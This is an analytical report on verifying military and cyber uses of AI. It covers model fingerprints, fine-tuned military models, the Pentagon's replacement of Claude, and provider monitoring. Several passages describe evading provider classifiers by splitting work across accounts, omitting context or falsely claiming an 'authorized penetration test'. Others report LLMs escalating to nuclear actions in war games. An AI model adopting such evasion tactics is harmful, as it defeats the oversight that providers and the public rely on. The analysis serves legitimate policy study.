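The evidence of GTG-1002's spying was in its account activity. An inspector would not have found Claude's weights on the hackers' computers, because Claude ran on Anthropic's service. At Anthropic, the inspector would have found a commercial model with the expected fingerprint. Tests might have shown that Claude could find and exploit software flaws, but honest security firms want the same ability.

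Inspecting the scaffold might not have revealed the espionage either, because a security firm and a spy can run the same copy of Cairn with the same model. The difference is in which addresses they enter and whether the systems' owners have given permission. An inspector would need to see the instructions and the list of targets, as at the invented air force headquarters.

Testing the model is more useful for estimating how dangerous an attack could be. An inspector who ran the three OpenAI models on Zero Energy would have had good reason to worry more about the Astra models than about Sol. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber risk includes the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", and the institute's results support that rating.

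A cap on models may therefore work better against hacking than against military planning. The strike-planning assistant gets much of its value from secret records that no stronger model could know. A hacker's scaffold can collect what it needs from the target as it goes, so the skill of the model is more likely to be the limit. GTG-1002 had a capable scaffold and dozens of targets but got into only a few of them. (Those organisations may also have had good defences, so this is weaker evidence than the institute's test.)

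A rule against training on military data would probably not prevent models from learning to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company could therefore produce a dangerous hacking model while trying to build a better programming assistant.

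The Zero Energy result also doesn't apply directly to the unmodified public model. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the scores don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9 reports that the institute tested a pre-launch version, and that OpenAI offers approved security users another version that refuses fewer requests. A fingerprint check would distinguish these versions from the public model only if OpenAI changed the weights, not if it only loosened filters outside the model.

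Open-weight models could eventually let hackers work without an account. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months, and the gap was smaller in later tests. If the 2025 gap held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about May and September 2027, though the institute cautions that its findings don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Hackers could then keep the weights on their own machines, as the users of `exploit_agent` already did with some of their models, and an unmodified copy would pass a fingerprint check.

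Inspecting a provider's weights can also mislead. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Otto reports that the forwarded data included surveillance footage of a tracked person, from a user probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army. An inspector who checked either company's own weights would have examined a model that didn't produce those answers.

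## Do military users need to change the weights?

Unlike hackers who rent access to a model, an air force that installs one on its own networks can have the provider or its own engineers retrain it. If the model needs retraining to be of much military use, a fingerprint check will reveal the altered copy. But a military that expects inspectors can leave the weights unchanged and lose little capability if instructions and retrieved records work about as well as retraining.

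### What suppliers have changed

Some suppliers retrain models for military customers. According to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less often than ordinary Claude when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic achieved this. But Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". At least one Claude model built for those networks therefore had altered weights, though Anthropic doesn't describe the training data or the size of the change.

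This is better evidence that agencies wanted altered weights than that they needed them. Anthropic built the Gov models from its government customers' feedback, so some agencies were presumably already using other Claude models.

It is less clear what "government-tuned" means on GenAI.mil. Vincent used that phrase and "military-tuned" but didn't describe any tuning. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* calls the product a custom version of ChatGPT with safeguards "at the model and platform level". A model-level safeguard could involve extra training, but OpenAI might also mean a filter. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it lists, such as chat and file uploads, don't require new weights. Tucker reports that the military versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have additional security functions, which could be ordinary software.

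The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes this definition of "OpenAI Mission Models" from a contract document obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and that the company rejected it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI's later contract for classified networks also has a section on refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text. It isn't public whether OpenAI supplied such models or changed any weights to do so.

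The contracts released so far don't settle the question for other companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the other three companies' contracts for classified networks.

| Model | Known or reported difference | Did the supplier change the weights? |
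|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals, better languages and document understanding | Yes, in at least one version |
| ChatGPT Mil | Custom version with extra safeguards | Undisclosed |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Extra security functions | Undisclosed |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | None described | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI Mission Models | "Minimal refusal rates", in disputed contract text | Undisclosed |
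| Defense Llama | Specialised for national security | Yes |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Trained on military documents | Yes |

The last two are models that other companies built for military use from open-weight ones. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to make Defense Llama. The developers of EdgeRunner 20B have published much more about their model, including a comparison with a leading commercial model.

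### Teaching a small model military knowledge

EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up founded by veterans, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). To create the training data, one language model summarised each military document, and another used the summary and a passage from the document to write questions and answers. A third approved, corrected or discarded each pair. This produced 1.6 million training records, and the company trained the final model on them for ten passes.

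FitzGerald and colleagues then compared the resulting model with GPT-5, one of the best models available at the time. They used four sets of military questions, covering combat arms (mainly infantry work), combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. A former US Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. Three Army officers checked the other three sets, which AI helped produce. Both models answered at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much they work through a question before answering. Another language model graded the answers.

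The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner made than GPT-5 at the same setting, calculated from the published figures. A win or loss for EdgeRunner means the difference was statistically significant.

| Reasoning setting | Combat arms (180 questions) | Combat medicine (446) | Cyber (142) | General (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% fewer, tie | 8% fewer, tie | 24% more, tie | 5% more, loss |
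| Medium | 27% fewer, tie | 32% more, tie | 39% more, tie | 5% fewer, win |
| High | 35% fewer, win | 69% more, loss | 9% fewer, tie | 5% fewer, win |

EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven, which is a good result for a model that can run on a laptop. Fine-tuning did little damage to its other abilities. Across six general benchmarks at three settings each, EdgeRunner was significantly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 comparisons.

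But the ties are weak evidence that the two models are equally good. With 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner could make 39% more errors than GPT-5 and still be counted as tied. FitzGerald and colleagues write that their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 in most cases "with 95%+ statistical significance", but failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none.

The tests may also favour EdgeRunner. The company sells the product and keeps the questions private for national security reasons, though it invites US military personnel and civil servants to request an audit. It made the AI-assisted test questions by adapting the process that produced the training data. FitzGerald and colleagues used different prompts and removed questions that closely matched the training records, but the test questions could still resemble the training data in style and subject. EdgeRunner did not win any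 comparison on the cyber questions, the only set a person wrote without AI.

The published results give errors only relative to GPT-5's, but the standard errors offer a clue to the actual scores. If a model gets a share $e$ of $n$ questions wrong, and each answer counts as simply right or wrong, the standard error as a fraction of $e$ is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{en}}.$$

For GPT-5 on the 5,000 general questions at medium reasoning, $r$ was 0.0173. If the company used the usual formula, this gives $e \approx 0.40$, meaning GPT-5 got about 40% of the questions wrong, compared with about 38% for EdgeRunner. An inspector who tested both models on military knowledge would struggle to tell which was built for the military. The high error rates suggest that both models would have benefited from looking things up.

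### Training on documents or looking them up

FitzGerald and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval. The models they tested answered the military questions without system prompts, the standing instructions that a scaffold normally supplies. GPT-5 therefore relied largely on what it had learned in training, while EdgeRunner had been fine-tuned on military documents. At the headquarters, GPT-5 would have had the relevant manual in its prompt.

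A fair test would need four conditions, one for each combination of fine-tuning and document retrieval. Let $a(w,d)$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly, where $w$ is 1 if its developers have fine-tuned it and $d$ is 1 if it can retrieve documents. The numbers here are invented.

| | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned model | 62% | 86% |

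Fine-tuning adds 12 points when the model works from memory but only one point when it can look up the answer. For a military that already has a searchable database, the value of changing the weights is

$$a(1,1) - a(0,1),$$

and the comparison with GPT-5 doesn't measure this.

The company could measure it with little computing power. Its four test sets contain 5,768 questions, so running each one once in all four conditions would take about 23,000 answers. One high-end consumer graphics card could generate them in about three days, assuming the answer length and speed that FitzGerald and colleagues report for other purposes.

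Retrieval probably makes up much of the difference. In Gao and colleagues' test on Army manuals, missed passages and overlooked answers were fairly uncommon, although those questions were probably easier than EdgeRunner's. EdgeRunner's product also uses retrieval. Users can select a document and ask about it, and the answer links to the passages.

Training makes the most sense for knowledge that changes slowly and that many tasks depend on, such as military vocabulary or how an infantry company works. A model that knows these things may also write better searches and notice when a retrieved passage is irrelevant. Retrieval is clearly better for facts that change by the hour, such as how much fuel is at Varrow.

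### Refusals

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the problem is how a model behaves. The Intercept reports that the public version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Refusing the general public is sensible, but an officer at the headquarters may have a lawful reason to ask. Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse work involving classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

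Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner AI's founder, gives a higher estimate of the problem. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* cites a paper he co-wrote in which agents based on well-known models rejected military commands about 98% of the time. That rate can't be typical of all military work, since GPT-4 planned an attack for Goecks and Waytowich. It probably depends heavily on which commands the researchers chose, and Saltsman's company sells an alternative to those models.

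Some restrictions are contract terms, which can be changed without altering the model's fingerprint. For example, Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids customers to analyse foreign intelligence, but a government addendum allows it when the intelligence was lawfully collected. Other refusals come from a model's training. Altering the weights seems worthwhile for these, since Anthropic produced the separate Claude Gov models partly to address them.

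Fewer refusals don't make a model competent at everything it agrees to do. Anthropic says it hasn't trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and didn't develop the Gov models for that use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. An inspector might detect a drop in refusals by asking the military and public versions the same questions, but couldn't tell from the answers whether the weights or a filter caused it.

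### Calming a model in a war game

Other kinds of behaviour can change a lot with a few words in the prompt. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted the war game in which all five models tested by Rivera and colleagues escalated. They had a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

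The researchers tried three additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words, each under 50 words. One summarised research on escalation. The second told the model to write down, before acting, how it would pursue its goals without provoking unwanted responses. The third told it to write down strategies for de-escalation. Separately, they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. They ran each version ten times.

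| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Research summary | Not given | 8% |
| Think about goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions. In the original version, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six across eight nations and ten games. Telling the model what to think about worked much better than giving it a 50-word summary of facts about escalation, although such a short summary is a weak test of retrieval. Elbaum and Panter suggest investigating fuller retrieval and fine-tuning.

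The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but a test of one small model in one scenario is too little evidence for that. It also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that only proposed peace talks would get an excellent score even though a general might find it useless.

The weights also affect escalation. In Rivera and colleagues' games, the model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Elbaum and Panter also cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in the same study, models were most aggressive when the prompt told them to play the United States or Britain. A military that wants less aggressive advice can therefore switch models, change the prompt, or do both, without fine-tuning. Presumably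 it could also use the prompt to get more aggressive advice, though Elbaum and Panter didn't try this. An inspector who tested the weights with a standard prompt would learn little about how the headquarters' version advises its officers.

### Output formats and foreign languages

Militaries also need models to produce output that other software can read, such as a drone command or an order in a fixed layout. Large commercial models can usually do this without further training if the prompt includes an example or a tool description, as they did in the StarCraft II and DroneServer tests. Small models may need training, as one of the drone models did before it would report its arrival.

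Languages are harder to add through a prompt. Retrieval can supply a glossary of military terms, but a model that barely understands a dialect won't interpret an intercepted conversation well, even with a dictionary. Anthropic chose to improve languages in Claude Gov, which is modest evidence for fine-tuning, though the company's announcement gives no scores. The advantage may be temporary, because a later public model could learn the same dialect from ordinary training data.

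### Small models for disconnected units

A submarine can't count on a connection to a data centre, and an enemy may cut a land unit's connection. FitzGerald and colleagues make this their main argument for small local models. According to Washington Technology, EdgeRunner AI is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships.

The speed comes from choosing a small model, not from fine-tuning it. FitzGerald and colleagues measured speed using the original gpt-oss-20b, which produced 262 tokens a second on a high-end graphics card and 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. A crew could download the original and get the same speed without changing its weights.

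Fine-tuning helps by reducing how much text the small model has to process. FitzGerald and colleagues assume that retrieval adds about 2,000 tokens to a typical question. The MacBook Air processes 365 tokens a second, so the retrieved text would delay an answer by about 5.5 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds on the graphics card. A medic with a weak laptop might notice the delay, but the headquarters wouldn't. Improving ability is a stronger reason to retrain small models, as the drone tests suggest.

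The disadvantage of fine-tuning is that someone has to repeat it for each new base model. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, and poor settings could ruin the result. In two runs with otherwise identical listed settings, raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) tenfold led to more than four times as many errors on the combat arms questions. Meanwhile, OpenAI has released much stronger models than GPT-5. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, or maybe every week. A headquarters that relies on prompts and retrieval can install the new leading model without waiting for a military version.

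A ban on military fine-tuning would therefore probably hamper a submarine more than a headquarters. The headquarters could run a large unmodified model, keep its knowledge in a database, and lose mainly the answers the model refused to give. The submarine's crew would have more reason to break the ban, and their altered weights could be on a laptop at sea, where an inspector would have great difficulty checking them.

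## Can one base model be swapped for another?

An air force that keeps its military knowledge in prompts and databases, rather than in the model's weights, should also find it easier to change models. If its strike-planning assistant works about as well with any strong model, the air force can keep using it when a rule blocks access to one of them. The best available test is the Pentagon's experience in 2026, when a contract dispute led it to replace Anthropic's Claude with competitors' models on its classified networks.

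### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms allowed most national security work but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic wanted to keep both restrictions.

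In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior government official argued that the restrictions left a large grey area, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate every use or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic answered that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that, as far as it knew, the restrictions had not affected a single government mission. Both sides could be right about the practical effects, since a restriction that has blocked nothing so far can still worry a military planning new uses.

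Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, as reported in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would require contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. On March 6, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products.

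The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk.

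On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case.

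### Seven months of replacement

Replacing Claude looked difficult at first. On March 4, Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported that Maven, the military's main targeting platform, used multiple prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Anthropic's technology. One of their sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier. CSIS quotes him as saying that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models because integrating with classified systems takes a lot of work.

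On March 17, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products it was using in the Iran war (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By that estimate, the first replacements would have arrived after the 38-day bombing campaign ended. An immediate ban might have disrupted the campaign, but the phase-out let the military keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives.

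The Marine Corps may have had less to rebuild, since it was still expanding its use of Maven. A Marine colonel said in March that the Corps' version would not use Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He said about 90% of all the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven's move was finished within about four months of the removal order.

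The Pentagon seems to have finished the rest by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news story, relays an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The story says the removal was about two months late because so many systems contained Claude, although October 5 was only five weeks after the original target of late August. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in an October 11 television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact.

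Neither account lists the systems involved, and Michael didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or queries. Even if a few copies of Claude remain, the Pentagon replaced its main classified language model in about seven months. That is quick for an organisation where, as an interviewee told Scientific American, installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

### A setting in the platform

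The hospital and the air force headquarters use the same weights for different purposes. Maven, by contrast, kept its targeting role while its weights changed completely. An inspector who had recorded Claude's fingerprint on Maven's servers in February would have found no match in October, and would have been badly wrong to conclude that the military had given up the capability.

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it works with many models. In the commercial version of its AI platform, users choose a model from a catalogue. A platform like this typically keeps its tools, data, permissions and saved prompts separate from the model. A translation layer converts each request into the chosen provider's format, then converts the answer back. At the headquarters, `check_munitions` could keep the same name, description and database connection whichever model called it, and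 the model's name could be one line in a settings file.

Programming tools have moved the same way. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 11 coding-agent scaffolds and found that eight supported the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that GTG-1002's hackers used to connect Claude to their tools. OpenAI's Codex can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code, its main competitor. Another scaffold, OpenHands, can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's equivalent interchangeably. The study compared how developers built the scaffolds, not how well they performed, so it is good evidence that the components are compatible but not that the work is as good after a switch.

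This flexibility was of little use to Maven at first. CSIS notes that running on classified networks severely limited which models were available, and Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on them. Palantir's software may have been ready for another model well before the Pentagon had one to connect. The eight agreements of May 2026 therefore probably did as much as the platform's design to make Claude replaceable.

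### What makes a swap costly

Any replacement must pass security reviews before it runs on a classified system, and staff have to disconnect the old model from each product separately. A provider that already has a cloud authorised for secret data can presumably skip some of the reviews, because the building, machines and cleared staff are in place.

Prompts can also depend on behavior specific to one model. Suppose the headquarters' old model always checked the munitions stock before proposing a weapon, so nobody wrote an instruction to do so. The new model might propose the weapon first. It might also write a time as "4 am" where the scheduling software accepts only `0400`, or make three tool calls at once when the scaffold is built to handle one. None of these faults is serious once found, but finding them takes testing. If the headquarters has 40 saved workflows, tries each on 50 cases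 and needs six minutes of an officer's time to grade each result, the grading alone takes 200 hours.

The officers have to adjust too. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own ways, which its users gradually learn. An officer who knows that the old model tended to miss the time on a fuel report will check the time, but may not suspect that the new model sometimes confuses airfields with similar names. Human review could therefore be least reliable in the weeks after a swap, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall.

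### How much of a scaffold carries over

Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues used an automated process to improve a coding scaffold that began with only a command line. The finished scaffold solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and its improvements carried over to models from other families. When Lin and colleagues tested the components separately, the gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (software that manages traffic between the model and its tools). The system prompt alone did not produce them. This is encouraging for anyone planning to swap models, because the prompt is probably the component most dependent on a particular model.

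Other results suggest that a replacement model may perform worse. The tuned improvements in *HarnessOpt-Bench* carried over only partly, and three of the 11 models that used Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server (27%) scored below 90% on routine missions with one common autopilot.

The cost of a swap has a temporary part and a lasting part. Let $B(M,H)$ again be the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$. The old model $M_1$ runs in $H_1$, which engineers have tuned for it, and $H_2$ is the scaffold after they retune it for the new model $M_2$. The loss on the first day is

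$$B(M_1,H_1) - B(M_2,H_1) = \underbrace{[B(M_1,H_1) - B(M_2,H_2)]}_{\text{lasting}} + \underbrace{[B(M_2,H_2) - B(M_2,H_1)]}_{\text{temporary}}.$$

If the old system scored 80, and the new model scored 68 in the unchanged scaffold and 79 after retuning, the military would lose 12 points at first but only one in the end. With a six-month phase-out, it could do most of the retuning before it needed the new system. A military that lost its model overnight in the middle of a war would have to use the new system before retuning it.

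### What the officials' praise is worth

Nobody has published such scores for Maven. Michael said that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". These are second-hand impressions from an official whose department was defending the removal in court. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude the classified network had, which may not have been the latest, so part of the improvement could have come from switching to a newer model from any company.

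Sankar has a commercial interest in saying the change had no operational impact, since he credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. In the same interview, he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour working days in the two weeks, that is a thousandfold reduction in labour. To support his claim about the swap, he would need to compare planning times with Claude in February and with its replacements in October, but Stan's account includes neither. The replacements were also probably not in use during the busiest weeks of the Iran campaign.

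Still, Maven's number of users roughly doubled between January and September, which would be surprising if the new models had been much worse.

### Whether a weaker model would have served

Claude's main substitutes, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were also frontier models. The swap is therefore good evidence that restricting one company's model achieves little while its competitors sell something similar. It is much weaker evidence against a cap on all models, because the Pentagon never had to manage without a frontier model. If every leading company had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, find a way to force the companies to drop them, or use open-weight and older models.

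Sankar's list of current models includes an open-weight model, NVIDIA's Nemotron. He said users building applications choose their own models, but Stan doesn't report how many choose Nemotron or what they use it for.

The answer probably depends on the job. Much of Maven works without a language model, and the 18th Airborne Corps achieved its staff savings before Palantir added Claude. Searching and summarising reports may not need the newest model either. Intelligence agencies had access to Claude 3 for such work in 2024, and in Gao and colleagues' tests larger models weren't consistently better at answering from retrieved passages. Model choice matters more in long tasks with many steps. Two frontier models did much better than the other commanders in the hardest drone missions. Michael said that relying on one model that fell behind the frontier would leave troops in a "suboptimal" position.

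The Pentagon could find out by replaying old work. It would take requests that Maven users made in February 2026, restore the database as it stood at the time, and run them through the same platform with four models:

- the version of Claude then in use
- the best current replacement
- the best open-weight model
- a frontier model from two years earlier

Each model would run once with the prompts unchanged and again after engineers had spent two weeks retuning them. Officers would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test would need simulated tools, because a different model may retrieve different records after its first step.

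The testers would also have to decide beforehand how much worse a model could be and still count as good enough. If Claude succeeds on a share $p$ of requests and the largest acceptable drop is $\delta$, the number of requests for each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

The first two numbers set a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by $\delta$ and an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good. With $p = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 790, a small sample for a platform with more than 100,000 users. Comparing the two models on the same requests would probably reduce $n$.

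If the open-weight model passed on every kind of request, neither a company's refusal nor a cap on new models would take away the capability Maven showed in February, because anyone could already have downloaded the substitute. If it passed on summaries but failed on long planning tasks, restrictions on frontier models could still limit the planning. The Pentagon has the records to run this test, but it would have good reason to keep a pass secret, because other militaries would learn from it that they could build something similar without an American supplier's permission.

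## What model providers can see, and where they lose sight

If a military still needs an American supplier's permission to use a model, that supplier may also be watching how the military uses it. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 spies because their requests ran on its service, and a company could in principle monitor an air force in the same way. An inspector might then learn things from the company's records that can't be learned from the weights. How much the company sees depends on who runs the computers and what the contract allows.

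### What the records contain

Provider telemetry is the records that a company can keep when it hosts its own model. For each request, these can include the account, the time, the network address, the full prompt and the output. The prompt includes everything the scaffold adds to the user's question. If the invented headquarters used a public service, one question about the bridge could also give the company the target file and the munitions count.

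No company has enough staff to read all this, so software sorts it first. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes classifiers as small models that monitor large ones and can potentially block some actions. Investigators can then examine the flagged accounts, look for others with the same payment details or habits, and suspend them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

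Rare violations are hard to find this way. Suppose a share $\pi$ of requests breaks the rules, and the classifier flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the innocent ones. The share of flagged requests that are real violations is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a military sends 100,000 requests a day and ten break the rules, a classifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$ flags nine violations and about 1,000 permitted requests. Checking all the flagged requests at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of staff time every day. An account that breaks the rules hundreds of times is much easier to catch.

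### What the records leave out

An engineer planning repairs and an officer planning a strike could both ask how much weight a bridge's central span can carry. A provider could often tell which of them was asking from the rest of the prompt, but a user who expects monitoring can leave out the context, split the job between accounts or take the sensitive part to another model. A user can also lie about the purpose. Lee (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, writes in the opinion article *Dark models* that the hackers who attacked Taiwan's government in July got past a model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test". The provider could have checked that claim only by asking the Taiwanese government.

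Military customers pose a further problem because much of their legitimate work concerns killing people, so a classifier that looked for violence would constantly flag routine targeting work. A rule on human control depends on whether a person made the decision, which happens outside the model. If the scaffold reports an officer's approval back to the model, the provider could see whether it took five seconds or an hour, which might be a clue. But the provider couldn't tell whether the officer had read the plan, or whether a script had waited an hour and then approved it.

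The provider also loses track of an output once it leaves the service. The same summary of enemy air defences could end up in a training exercise or a strike order.

### Who holds the records in each setting

| Setting | Who holds the logs | Who can update or stop the model | Who could report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's public service | The provider | The provider | The provider's investigators |
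| Government cloud | The military or its cloud host, and the provider if the contract allows | Depends on the contract | Cleared staff of the provider or cloud host, military users |
| Air-gapped network | The military | The military, which installs any new version the provider delivers | Military users and contractors on site |
| Open-weight model on the user's machines | The user, if anyone keeps them | The user | Insiders, or victims who notice |

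The contract matters most in a government cloud, where OpenAI and Anthropic have described nearly opposite arrangements.

### OpenAI's terms

In its February 28, 2026 account, OpenAI listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It said it would run its own safety software in the cloud, post cleared engineers with the government, and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It said this arrangement, which includes classifiers it runs and updates, would let it "independently verify" that nobody violated these limits. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

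Two days later, the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. It also said the department had assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

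OpenAI can check the exclusion of the NSA fairly easily, because it mainly needs to know which office each account belongs to, though someone in a permitted office could still forward answers to the NSA. The weapons limit is harder to check. OpenAI describes it as a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons, but the published contract forbids the system to direct them independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A classifier could spot a request to send a drone at a target, but it would struggle to work out whether a policy required a person's approval for that weapon, or whether someone had already given it. The surveillance clause is also hard to check, because it forbids "intentionally" using the system that way, and a prompt may not reveal the intention.

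Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) raises two other objections. What counts as lawful can change, and in March OpenAI was still planning to build some of the technical systems meant to enforce its limits. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published excerpt supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the support is weaker for the general permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which has no date.

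OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so The Intercept (2026) argued that the public was being asked to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was criticising a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his company. Neither criticism shows that the classifiers fail, but so far only OpenAI and its customer can check the results, and an international agreement would need a more independent check.

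### Anthropic's filings

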